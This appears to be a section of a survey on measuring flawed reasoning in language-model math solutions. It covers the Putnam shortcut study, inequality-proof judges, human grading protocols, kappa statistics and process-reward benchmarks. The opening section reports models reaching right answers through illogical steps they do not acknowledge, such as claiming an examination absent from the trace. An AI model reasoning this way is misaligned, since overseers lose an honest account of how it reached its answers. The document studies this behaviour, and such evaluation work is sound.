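### Shortcuts on Putnam problems

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition. An "unfaithful illogical shortcut" is a clearly illogical step that leads to a right but unjustified conclusion, with no acknowledgment of the shortcut in the trace. The model should also label the step illogical when given it in a separate conversation.

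They looked for such steps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university mathematics competition. They used 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess, which ruled out yes-or-no questions, and kept only the solutions with right answers. A language model picked out the steps that led to each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each of those steps. A step passed only if all of the following held:

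- The answer depends on the step, and the rest of the trace contains no valid route around it.
- The model doesn't withdraw the step, replace it or admit that it is flawed.
- The step makes an obviously invalid deduction, and isn't just a reasonable calculation with some lines missing.
- The deduction makes the answer easier to reach.

One of the researchers then reviewed every flagged solution by hand.

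One problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The only answer is *n* = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards, though the trace contains no such examination.

The table shows how many right-answer solutions were judged to contain a shortcut after the manual review, and how many Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged when the researchers repeated the search with it as the judge. "Thinking" models are trained to reason at length before they answer.

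| Model | Thinking | After manual review | Flagged by Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 13 (19%) | 24 (35%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 5 (4%) | 26 (23%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 3 (4%) | 22 (28%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 2 (1%) | 17 (10%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No | 10 (20%) | 22 (43%) |
| QwQ 32B Preview | Yes | 1 (1%) | 19 (17%) |

(The paper gives Qwen 2.5 72B 41 right answers in one place and 51 in others. The table uses 51.)

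Sonnet 4.6, the new judge, flagged 130 solutions, while only 34 of those flagged by the original judge survived manual review. The new figures probably predate any manual review. Arcuschin and colleagues report an average gap between thinking and non-thinking models of 17.1 points with the original judge and 18.7 with the new one. The reviewed counts give a gap of only about 12 points, so the 17.1 probably predates the review too. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of steps, but this is weak evidence that they agree on shortcuts, because neither flagged most steps.

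In all three pairs, the thinking model has the lower rate. The researchers equate "thinking" with training on rewards for verifiable answers, which is a form of outcome-based training. However, the models in a pair can also differ in other ways, and no comparison includes a process-trained model.

The researchers also tested whether models recognize their own shortcuts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without thinking, and DeepSeek R1 flagged a step in all 20 of their flawed solutions. The other three models did so in 4 of 14. If the definition of a shortcut requires the model to recognize it, 10 of the 34 solutions shouldn't count.

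Even the 20 out of 20 result needs careful interpretation, because the models also flagged many other solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking flagged 53 of its own 69 solutions. Its results for individual steps are more convincing, since it flagged 17 of the 21 steps that the researchers had confirmed as shortcuts and only 88 of the other 1,240. This shows that the model can recognize shortcuts afterwards, but not that it recognized them while writing.

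Shortcuts don't seem to require memorized answers. The researchers ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten problems from the December 2024 Putnam, held after the model's training data ended. The judge flagged 17 shortcuts, and manual review confirmed 14 of them.

They also had the model retry the 13 problems where it had taken a shortcut. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 (65%) contained a shortcut. The researchers compare this with the original 19%, which covers only solutions with right answers. Shortcuts appeared in 5 (38%) of the 13 new solutions with right answers and in 12 of the 13 with wrong answers, so the main results probably leave out many of the shortcuts that models take.

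### Separate judges for inequality proofs

Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, look for specific kinds of shortcut. They commissioned 200 new problems from medalists at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Some problems ask for the best constant in an inequality. For example, the largest *C* for which *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) always holds is 2. Others ask which sign, such as ≥ or <, belongs between two expressions. The researchers told the models to give clear and rigorous steps.

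A separate language-model judge checks each solution for each kind of fault:

- The toy-case judge looks for general conclusions that rest on a few special values or on extreme cases. The model may still use examples to explore the problem or to disprove a claim.
- The logical-gap judge looks for important claims without a justification, such as "a numerical check confirms" with no numbers. It accepts simple algebra and well-known theorems.
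- The approximation judge looks for rounded values in place of exact ones.
- The computation judge turns the solution's numerical equations into code and runs them.

On average, across two dozen models from 2024 and early 2025, 85.0% of solutions had a logical gap, 59.7% misused a toy case, 26.9% misused an approximation and 6.8% contained a calculation error. These figures include solutions with wrong answers. The models got 43.0% of answers right, but only 5.0% of solutions had a right answer and passed all four judges. About 88% of the solutions with right answers therefore failed at least one judge (1 − 5.0/43.0).

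This is partly due to the type of question. A random guess at the sign is right one time in six, so a model can often get the answer without a proof. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore left out questions with easily guessed answers.

The rules are also strict. The approximation judge rejects any arithmetic with rounded values, even when the rounding doesn't change the conclusion. In one example, a model adds rounded values for a particular triangle, gets 114.7, and concludes that the sum is greater than 114. The exact sum is about 114.6, so the conclusion is correct, but the judge still flags it.

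Sheng and colleagues tested the judges against human labels on 80 solutions. The toy-case judge was right 91% of the time, the logical-gap and approximation judges 96%, and the computation judge 71%. The researchers had tried several language models in each role on the same 80 solutions, so the accuracies of the ones they picked may be slightly inflated. In the logical-gap role, the models' accuracy ranged from 65% to 96%.

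Later models do much better. On the public leaderboard for the IneqMath benchmark, GPT-5 got 66.5% of answers right, and 47.0% of its solutions also passed every judge. About 29% of its solutions with right answers therefore failed at least one judge. Grok 4, from July 2025, got more answers right (76.0%), but only 8.0% of its solutions passed every judge, and 86% had a logical gap. These scores don't show whether Grok 4 had no argument or just didn't write it down.

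The leaderboard also shows why the separate rates are hard to interpret alone. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, passed the toy-case judge on 90.5% of problems but never passed the logical-gap judge. A solution can pass the toy-case judge simply because it tries no examples. Tight length limits can also raise pass rates. When the limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 10,000 to 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), its share of correct answers rose from 7% to 68%, but its pass rate with the approximation judge fell from 100% to 91%.

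### The same step under three definitions

The table applies the three sets of grading instructions to some common faults. "Probably" or "possibly" marks a case that the instructions don't settle.

| What the model does | Miracle Steps taxonomy | Putnam study | Inequality judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a general rule after testing a few cases | Inductive overgeneralization | Shortcut, if the answer depends on it | Toy case |
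| Divides by *x* without ruling out zero | Neglected precondition | Probably not a shortcut | Possibly a logical gap |
| Leaves out several lines of correct algebra | Possibly a flaw | Not a shortcut | Logical gap, unless the algebra is simple |
| Makes an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the answer | Outcome irrelevance | Not a shortcut | Calculation error |
| Recalls the answer and writes a valid derivation | Not a flaw | Not a shortcut | Not a flaw |

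### Hiding the answer from the grader

Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Beg to Differ*, tried a method that doesn't need a list of faults. They gave six models multiple-choice questions, mostly on history and government, in six languages. They then removed the final answer from each trace and asked graders which option the remaining reasoning supported, or whether it was inconclusive. If the graders' choice differed from the model's answer, the reasoning didn't support that answer.

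Two human graders chose the same option 80% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70). A language model graded about 66,000 traces in the same way. The mismatch rate ranged from 0.9% to 3.1% in English and from 8.5% to 13.3% in Korean, depending on the model. The Korean traces were machine-translated before grading, which could explain some of the difference. The rates include both right and wrong answers.

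These rates may be too low because Ovalle and colleagues kept only the traces for which the language model named one of the options. This seems to exclude the traces it labeled inconclusive, which have the least support for any answer. The rates are also uncertain because the language model matched the human consensus on only 15 of 24 test cases (62.5%).

Hiding the answer detects shortcuts best when the model jumps to its conclusion at the end. If the model states its conclusion early and then argues for it, the remaining text still points to the same option, so the trace passes.

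## Having people grade the steps

After researchers define what counts as a wrong step, graders have to apply the definition to hundreds of solutions, and they often disagree. Uesato and colleagues described in detail how they found, tested and checked their graders, including what went wrong. Later teams adapted this process to much harder mathematics.

### Recruiting and testing graders

Uesato and colleagues considered grading a special skill, even for solutions to school word problems, so they tested 91 candidates. The test used solutions in which three of the researchers had all picked the same step as the first major mistake. Candidates had to find that step in at least three out of four solutions, and 21 passed.

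The test had only four solutions, so a candidate who finds the first mistake just 60% of the time still has a 48% chance of passing, compared with 95% for one who finds it 90% of the time. The test also used only mistakes that were clear enough for three researchers to agree on. The trace error rate depends on solutions with right answers, where mistakes are often subtler, and passing the test didn't show that a grader could find these subtler mistakes.

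Competition proofs need graders who could plausibly have solved the problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains human verdicts on 5,062 proofs by language models. All 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of their country's selection for it. The researchers contacted each judge personally and assigned undergraduate problems only to judges qualified to grade them.

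Judges could also abstain if a proof was outside their expertise or too convoluted to follow, and they could mark a verdict as uncertain. This is better than forcing a guess, but abstentions can bias an error rate, because proofs that judges can't follow are probably worse than average. Researchers should report the number of abstentions for each model.

### Writing instructions that graders can follow

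Uesato and colleagues asked graders to mark the first major mistake, if there was one. At first they also asked for a corrected version of the wrong step, but they dropped this because they couldn't explain the task precisely enough. Some graders wrote the result of a calculation before the calculation itself. Others stuck to the reference solution even when the model had started on a different, valid approach. The researchers also had no easy way to measure whether two graders' corrections agreed.

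A trial run can reveal problems like these before they affect the data. In the trial for the Open Proof Corpus, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, with roughly 35% of them graded twice. The researchers encouraged questions about even small ambiguities and revised the instructions afterwards. The final version tells judges to accept a proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7 in a competition. The rules for borderline cases are quite specific:

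- A proof can still pass if it contains a small computational mistake that is easy to fix, misses an edge case that is easy to settle, or skips a step that follows with little work.
- It fails if it calls a step trivial when the step isn't obvious, leaves out heavy algebra, or generalizes from a pattern without proving it.
- It also fails if it cites a theorem that a judge can't quickly find online.

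The models weren't supposed to skip steps, so the judges assumed that a model couldn't derive any step it called trivial.

Under these rules, a proof with one harmless arithmetic slip can still count as "correct", though a strict trace error rate would count it as flawed. The rule about heavy algebra, by contrast, can fail a proof even if every written step is true.

### What graders should see

Uesato and colleagues showed graders the problem, the reference solution and the model's solution. A reference solution saves time and helps graders notice when a model has misread the problem. It can also bias them against other methods, as the failed correction task suggests. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) gave their experts a reference solution and a marking scheme, but told them to treat the scheme as a guide and give credit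 for valid alternatives.

Graders who measure a trace error rate see only solutions with right answers. They will probably work this out, and may then read less carefully. One precaution is to mix in some solutions with planted errors. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made 48 such solutions by damaging correct proofs to test language models as graders. Planted errors can test human graders too. If graders find only 60% of them, they are probably missing many real errors as well, as long as the planted ones are about as hard to spot.

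Graders shouldn't know which model wrote a solution, especially if they expect one model to be better. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) removed the models' names and converted the solutions to PDF files. However, they added five of their eleven models after the first round of grading, and the solutions from those five weren't fully anonymous. The five include all four models that scored above 5%. Grader bias probably doesn't explain why those four did better, since the lowest of them scored 8.0 points out of 42 and the best fully anonymous model scored 2.0. But the incomplete anonymity makes smaller differences harder to trust.

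Even with the models' names removed, a grader could learn to recognize a model by its style after a few solutions. Petrov and colleagues describe the solutions of two OpenAI models as clear and well organized, and those of two others as chaotic. Shuffling all the models' solutions together at least keeps any one model from being graded mostly after graders have become stricter or more tired.

After several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues also began giving the judges summaries by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, that pointed out possible gaps without giving a verdict. The judges said the summaries made them faster and more accurate. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

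That check could have missed a small effect. The model had also written about a third of the proofs, and its verdicts were right for 81% of those, compared with 83% to 87% for other models' proofs. If two judges rely on the same summary, they may overlook the same error and appear to agree.

### Labelling solutions twice

The usual way to find out how much labels depend on the grader is to have two people grade the same solution. Uesato and colleagues did this for 20% of the problems in their training data. They then removed all the labels from the 4 of 21 graders who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. Those 4 had produced 21% of the labels, and removing their labels reduced the number of problems from 675 to 530.

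Removing graders for disagreeing is risky because the grader who disagrees may be the only one who noticed a subtle error. The researchers therefore checked the disputed cases and found that the graders they removed had usually been wrong.

The remaining graders agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. The researchers note that this is slightly too high, because they calculated it on the same problems they had used to remove graders. They think the effect is small, since graders tended to agree with the others either very often or rarely.

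For the evaluation, two people graded each of 200 solutions with right answers from each of ten models. This time they only had to agree on whether the whole trace was correct, but agreement still fell to 87% and kappa to 0.34.

Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop to the kind of solution being graded. Solutions with a wrong final answer often contain an obvious mistake, but when the final answer is right, it can be much less clear whether a step is wrong. The solution that a grader marked as flawed because of a blank line is an extreme case of this.

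This explanation is plausible, but kappa also depends on how common flawed solutions are, so it would probably have fallen even if the mistakes had been equally easy to see.

### Cohen's kappa

Two graders who pass almost everything will agree most of the time, even if they flag solutions at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

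Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept their own flagging rate but chose which solutions to flag at random. Kappa is 1 if they always agree, 0 if their agreement equals chance agreement, and negative if it is lower.

Suppose two graders read the same 200 traces, with these invented results:

| | Second grader flags it | Second grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
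| First grader flags it | 9 | 13 | 22 |
| First grader passes it | 13 | 165 | 178 |
| Total | 22 | 178 | 200 |

The two graders agree on 9 + 165 = 174 traces, or 87%. Each flags 22 traces, or 11%. By chance, both would flag a trace 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.2% of the time and both would pass it 0.89 × 0.89 = 79.2% of the time, so chance agreement is 80.4%. Kappa is (0.870 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.34.

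The 87% agreement comes mainly from traces that both graders passed. Of the 22 traces that at least one grader flagged, both flagged only 9, or 41%. The 41% matters more than the 87% for identifying flawed traces.

Kappa can be misleading for models that rarely make mistakes, because it falls when flawed traces are rare even if the graders are just as accurate. The table shows how agreement between two hypothetical graders changes with the share of traces that are flawed. Each grader finds 90% of flawed traces and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and their errors are independent.

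| Flawed traces | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.72 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.56 |
| 2% | 90% | 0.23 |

The graders are equally good in every row. Kappa falls because false alarms make up a growing share of their flags, and different graders rarely raise false alarms on the same trace. Careful graders can therefore have a low kappa, but a low kappa still means that a single grader's flag is weak evidence that a particular trace is flawed.

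The two kappas that Uesato and colleagues report also come from different tasks. In the training data, graders chose one of a solution's steps (about six on average) or said that there was no mistake, so they would rarely have agreed by chance. Agreement of 92% and a kappa of 0.915 imply chance agreement of only about 6%, which seems low for so few options. Uesato and colleagues may have calculated chance agreement differently, but even if it had been 30%, kappa would have been 0.89.

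### Combining two graders' labels

When two graders disagree about a trace, researchers have to decide whether it counts as flawed. In the example with 200 traces, the trace error rate is 4.5% if both graders have to flag a trace, 17.5% if one grader is enough, and 11% if researchers average the two graders' rates.

Uesato and colleagues report the average and give the other two figures as a range. For one model, the average was 11.4%, with a range of 4.8% to 18.0%, which is close to the invented example. The range is useful because readers can calculate from it how often the graders disagreed, which for this model was on 18.0 − 4.8 = 13.2% of traces.

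The same calculation gives a kappa slightly below zero for the model with the lowest average, 3.4%. Its range was 0.0% to 6.8%, so the two graders never flagged the same trace. They agreed on 93.2% of its traces, but two people who each flagged 3.4% at random would have agreed on about 93.4%. Some of the flagged traces may well contain real errors that one grader noticed and the other missed, but the labels don't show which ones.

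Other studies use a third opinion. Hsu, Tang and Yen (2025), in *MathEDU*, had three experts mark the errors in 4,048 solutions written by students. They used the majority's label, and all three experts looked again at any case without a majority. On the type of error, the experts reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. (Alpha is similar to kappa but works with any number of graders.)

Another option is adjudication, in which someone reviews the disputed cases and decides. Uesato and colleagues did this themselves for the 162 solutions they used to check their reward models.

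Each rule changes the reported rate in its own way. Suppose that 20 of 200 traces are really flawed, and that each grader finds 60% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, again independently. The true trace error rate is 10%. On average, the rules would give these results:

| Rule | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graders | 7.2 | 0.5 | 3.8% |
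| Either grader | 16.8 | 17.6 | 17.2% |
| Average of the two | 12.0 | 9.0 | 10.5% |
| Majority of three | 13.0 | 1.3 | 7.1% |
| Perfect adjudication of disagreements | 16.8 | 0.5 | 8.6% |

The average happens to come closest to the truth because each grader misses 8 flawed traces and wrongly flags 9 sound ones, so the mistakes nearly cancel out. If the graders missed fewer flawed traces or wrongly flagged more sound ones, the average would be too high.

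A majority vote removes most false alarms but still misses many errors. Even a perfect adjudicator underestimates the error rate, because they see only the disputed traces and not the errors that both graders missed. The adjudicator could estimate how many errors both graders missed by also reviewing a random sample of the traces that both passed.

The rule also affects comparisons between models. If a second model has flawed reasoning in 20% of its traces, twice as many as the first, the same graders would report 7.4% against 3.8% when both have to flag a trace. This understates both rates but nearly preserves their ratio. When one flag is enough, they would report 24.6% against 17.2%, and the second model would look only 1.4 times as bad because of the many false alarms added to both rates.

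With only two graders and no adjudication, it's often hard to estimate the true rate of flawed traces precisely. In the original table, both graders flagged 9 of the 200 traces, and each flagged another 13 alone. Two extreme cases fit these counts equally well if the graders make mistakes independently. If they never miss an error, about 8 traces (4%) are flawed, and the other flags are false alarms. If they never raise a false alarm, about 54 (27%) are flawed, and each grader finds only 41% of them. The true rate could be even higher than 27% if graders tend to miss the same subtle errors, as seems likely.

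All these rules treat each trace as a single unit, so two graders can count as agreeing when they flag the same trace for different steps, even though each has rejected the other's reason. Researchers can check how often this happens by recording the step each grader flagged as well as the verdict.

### Expert grading of full proofs

Competition-level proofs take experts much longer to read, and many earn partial credit. Petrov and colleagues tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, the American mathematical olympiad, shortly after the competition. Each model tried every problem four times, giving 264 solutions. Four experts graded the solutions from 0 to 7, with two assigned to each problem, so each expert read 132.

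The USAMO doesn't publish its marking schemes, so the team wrote its own from solutions it found on forums and checked. It also practised on three problems from the year before. Each expert graded independently and wrote down a reason for every partial mark, and the final scores are averages of the two experts' grades. The experts also recorded the first wrong or poorly explained step, which connects a proof score to step-level grading. The most common fault was flawed logic, such as an unjustified leap.

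Ma and colleagues had five experts grade 435 proofs from six competitions on the same scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality. Using the model saved a lot of work, but it had also written a third of the proofs, so its schemes may sometimes have favoured its own approach. After a practice phase, 41% of the proofs were graded by more than one expert, and the experts settled their disagreements by discussion.

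| Study | Graders | Graded more than once | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekoninck and colleagues | 13 | About 10% of 5,062 proofs | Correct or incorrect | 90.4% gave the same verdict |
| Ma and colleagues | 5 | 41% of 435 proofs | 0 to 7 | 87.5% within one point |
| Ospanov and colleagues | 2 | All 48 proofs | 0 to 7 | 58% gave the same score, 85% within one point |

The percentages measure different things, although they look similar. Two experts who give a proof 4 and 5 points agree within one point, but under the rules of the Open Proof Corpus one has failed the proof and the other has passed it. Agreement within one point is also easy to reach if most proofs earn zero. Ospanov and colleagues avoided that problem by planting errors to match randomly chosen target scores. They also report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. This version of kappa weights each disagreement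 by the square of the difference in points, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

Dekoninck and colleagues use the 90.4% agreement between judges to estimate how often a single judge is wrong. If each judge errs independently with probability *p*, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*², and *p* is about 5%. This assumes that judges are as likely to fail a correct proof as to pass an incorrect one, but the researchers also report that most disagreements came from a judge overlooking an error. About 57% of the proofs were incorrect, so if every disagreement came from an overlooked error, each judge would miss about 9% of incorrect proofs. That rate would be higher if both judges passed the same incorrect proof more often than they would by chance.

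Even so, these verdicts seem much more reliable than the trace labels for school problems, although the raw agreement is almost the same (90% and 87%). If the proofs graded by two judges had the same mix of correct and incorrect as the whole collection, kappa would be about 0.80. When one judge called a proof incorrect, the other would have agreed about 92% of the time, compared with 41% in the example with 200 traces. The judges had more expertise and more detailed instructions. High scores on these measures were also easier to reach because more than half of the proofs were incorrect.

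One part of the Open Proof Corpus comes close to measuring a trace error rate. For 112 problems from competitions that mark only the final answer, the researchers kept solutions with right answers and had judges check the reasoning. Requiring a correct proof reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. The judges are wrong about 5% of the time, which probably isn't enough to create such a large gap between the models by chance. Some of the gap could still come from how the two models write, because judges were told to fail any proof that leaves out heavy algebra, even if the model did the algebra correctly before writing its solution.

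## Testing graders on benchmarks of known step errors

A grader that misses errors or raises false alarms will report the wrong error rate. Researchers can measure both kinds of mistake by giving the grader solutions in which experts have already located the errors. Several teams have published such solutions as benchmarks, which they use mainly to test process reward models (PRMs) and general language models prompted to look for mistakes.

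### The solutions in ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four public test sets. GSM8K has school word problems, while MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH have competition problems, some at olympiad level. Twelve open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families generated the solutions.

Some of these models put a blank line after almost every sentence, and others wrote long paragraphs. To make the steps more uniform, the researchers removed all the line breaks and had a Qwen model divide the text again. The Qwen model changed the wording in fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers dropped any whose final answer had changed.

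Half of the solutions from each source have right answers and half have wrong ones. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or reported none. They hesitated over problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more read it, until three had given the same label. The researchers discarded a solution if no three of the five annotators agreed, which removed about 30% of the annotated solutions. They also discarded the under 1% of solutions that had a wrong answer but no error the annotators could find.

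| Source | Solutions | Flawed, among those with right answers | First three annotators agreed (flawed solutions) | First three annotators agreed (sound solutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 400 | 7 of 200 (3.5%) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 1,000 | 94 of 500 (18.8%) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 1,000 | 161 of 500 (32.2%) | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 1,000 | 259 of 500 (51.8%) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

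Annotators agree less as the problems get harder. They always agree less on flawed solutions than on correct ones, partly because they have to both notice an error and pick the same step. The table covers only the solutions the researchers kept, so the annotators disagreed more often than it shows.

The trace error rates in the third column rise steeply with difficulty. Lewkowycz and colleagues had reported this pattern for Minerva in 2022, in a much smaller sample, although Zheng and colleagues believe they were the first to show it. Zheng and colleagues balanced their sample between weak and strong models, so the rates don't describe any one model. The rates may also be too low, because annotators found it harder to agree on flawed solutions, and the discarded 30% probably contained more than its share of them.

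### How the score works

A grader receives the problem and the numbered steps, and returns the number of the first wrong step or a code for "no error". One problem asks for the whole number *n* from 0 to 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduces 568° to 208°. In the third step, it uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and it gets 28 instead of 152. The grader gets credit only if it identifies the third step.

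Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which the grader names the right step, and *b* the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a grader can't score well by passing everything or flagging everything. On the GSM8K problems, one Qwen mathematics model passed every sound solution but located only 15.5% of the errors. Its plain average would be about 58%, but its score is 26.8%. (Papers call this score "F1", a name that usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

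| Grader | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |

All five graders date from 2024. The first three are general language models, and the two of these that reason at length before answering, o1-mini and QwQ, did best. A PRM trained on PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues published, held up better on hard problems than the other PRMs in the test.

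Zheng and colleagues think much of this comes from how training data is labeled. Several of the weaker PRMs learned from automatic labels, which count a step as correct if a model can still reach the right answer from it. On hard problems, models often reach the right answer through wrong steps, so more of these labels are wrong. Skywork-PRM-7B gives each step a score, and the cutoff between right and wrong steps may also have lowered its results, because the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on GSM8K, the easiest source.

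Researchers still use ProcessBench to test new PRMs. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, trained a PRM without labels. It was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same base model used directly as a judge. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained a PRM with 4 billion parameters partly on PRM800K, and it scored 65.8. That is well below o1-mini's score from 2024, but a PRM this small takes little enough compute to run on every step of a large training run.

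### From a score to an error rate

ProcessBench measures a grader's accuracy separately on flawed and sound solutions, so its score doesn't depend on the proportion that are flawed. This makes the score useful for comparing graders. But the error rate a grader reports does depend on that proportion, and a grader with a good score can still estimate the error rate poorly.

Suppose a grader passes 90% of sound traces and flags 70% of flawed ones. Its score is 2 × 0.9 × 0.7 / 1.6, or 0.79, about the same as GPT-4o's on GSM8K. If it then grades 1,000 traces with correct answers, of which 50 (5%) are flawed, it will flag 35 of the flawed traces and 95 of the 950 sound ones. The measured error rate is 13%, more than twice the true rate, and nearly three-quarters of the flags are false alarms.

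A second grader that passes 70% of sound traces and flags 90% of flawed ones would also score 0.79. The table shows the results each grader would produce.

| Traces that are really flawed | Passes 90% of sound, flags 70% of flawed | Passes 70% of sound, flags 90% of flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 33% |
| 10% | 16% | 36% |
| 25% | 25% | 45% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |

The first grader measures the share of flawed traces correctly when the true share is 25%, because its misses and false alarms then cancel out. It overestimates lower shares and underestimates higher ones. Both graders also understate the differences between models. For example, the first grader measures true rates of 10% and 5% as 16% and 13%.

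Real graders with similar scores can differ widely in how often they wrongly flag sound solutions. On the MATH problems, GPT-4o scored 63.6 and the PRM trained on PRM800K scored 62.6, but GPT-4o wrongly flagged 23.4% of the sound solutions, compared with 9.9% for the PRM. If they kept the same accuracies on a set where 5% of traces are flawed, the measured error rate would be at least 25% with GPT-4o and at least 12% with the PRM.

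These figures are minimums because ProcessBench counts a flawed solution as a miss if the grader flags the wrong step. To measure a trace error rate, a grader only has to flag the solution as flawed, so its sensitivity for that purpose can be higher than its ProcessBench accuracy on flawed solutions.

ProcessBench scores, however, probably overstate how well a grader finds errors in solutions with correct final answers, which are the only solutions a trace error rate covers. Of the benchmark's 2,221 flawed solutions, 1,700 have wrong final answers. Errors are probably easier to find in these, since a capable grader can solve the problem itself and look for where the solution goes wrong. On GSM8K, 200 of the 207 flawed solutions have wrong answers, so a high score there is almost no evidence that a grader can find errors in solutions with correct answers.

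Evaluators can avoid this problem because ProcessBench records whether each final answer is right. Among solutions with right final answers, they can measure sensitivity on the 521 that contain a flawed step and specificity on the 1,179 that don't, and report the two separately. Only seven of the 521 come from GSM8K, which is too few to estimate sensitivity on GSM8K alone.

### Planted errors and other subjects

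Finding natural errors takes a lot of expert time. *PRMBench* (2025) avoids most of that work by using a language model to insert errors into fully correct solutions from PRM800K. The location of each error is known in advance, so people only need to check the result. The benchmark contains about 6,200 cases with 83,000 labelled steps.

The drawback of planted errors is that they may look different from the errors a model makes by itself. A model that goes wrong usually continues in the same style and with the same confidence, while an edited step may clash with the text around it, and a grader could learn to spot the clash. Graders trained on PRM800K may also have seen the original solutions, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves those graders out of its PRMBench comparison.

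PRMBench also calculates its score differently from ProcessBench, taking the plain average of one F1 score for solutions with errors and another for fully correct solutions. Scores on the two benchmarks therefore aren't directly comparable.

*MR-Ben* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers more subjects, with 5,975 solutions to questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, medicine, logic and coding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral Medium generated the solutions in early 2024. Two annotators labelled each solution, a quality controller settled their disagreements, and other annotators then reviewed the labels.

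The instructions define the first error as a step with a wrong condition, assumption or calculation that prevents later steps from reaching the right result. This definition works for solutions with wrong answers, but annotators also had to label flawed solutions that reached the right answer, and it fits those poorly.

A grader in MR-Ben has to judge the solution, locate the first error and explain it. The final score is a weighted sum of three numbers:

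- the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones, with negative values counted as zero
- the share of incorrect solutions in which the grader finds the first wrong step
- the share in which it also explains the error correctly, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo

Zeng and colleagues chose the weights that best separated the models they tested, so the resulting score is useful for ranking graders but isn't the share of errors found. OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, had the best average, 58.9 without worked examples and 59.8 with one. Without examples, it scored 69.8 in mathematics and 46.1 in logic. A grader that does well on mathematical traces may therefore need a separate test before anyone uses it in another subject.

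They also tested whether it helps to tell a grader that a solution is wrong. With this hint, Llama 3 70B located the first error in 34.6% of solutions, up from 14.5%. GPT-4 Turbo barely improved, from 40.9% to 41.6%. The weaker model seems to have missed many errors because it treated solutions as correct by default. This is a serious weakness when measuring trace error rates, where every solution's final answer is right and so gives no hint of an error.

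An older benchmark, from *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), deliberately uses simpler symbolic tasks, such as checking whether brackets match, where mistakes are clear and annotators don't need expert knowledge. It labels the correctness of the answer and the reasoning separately, so evaluators can identify solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

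### Proofs by stronger models

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a much harder test in *Hard2Verify*. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote one solution per problem. The researchers removed solutions that were broken or that packed their reasoning into a few long, dense steps, which left 200 of the 240. Errors are easy to miss in dense steps, so this filter may have made the benchmark somewhat easier.

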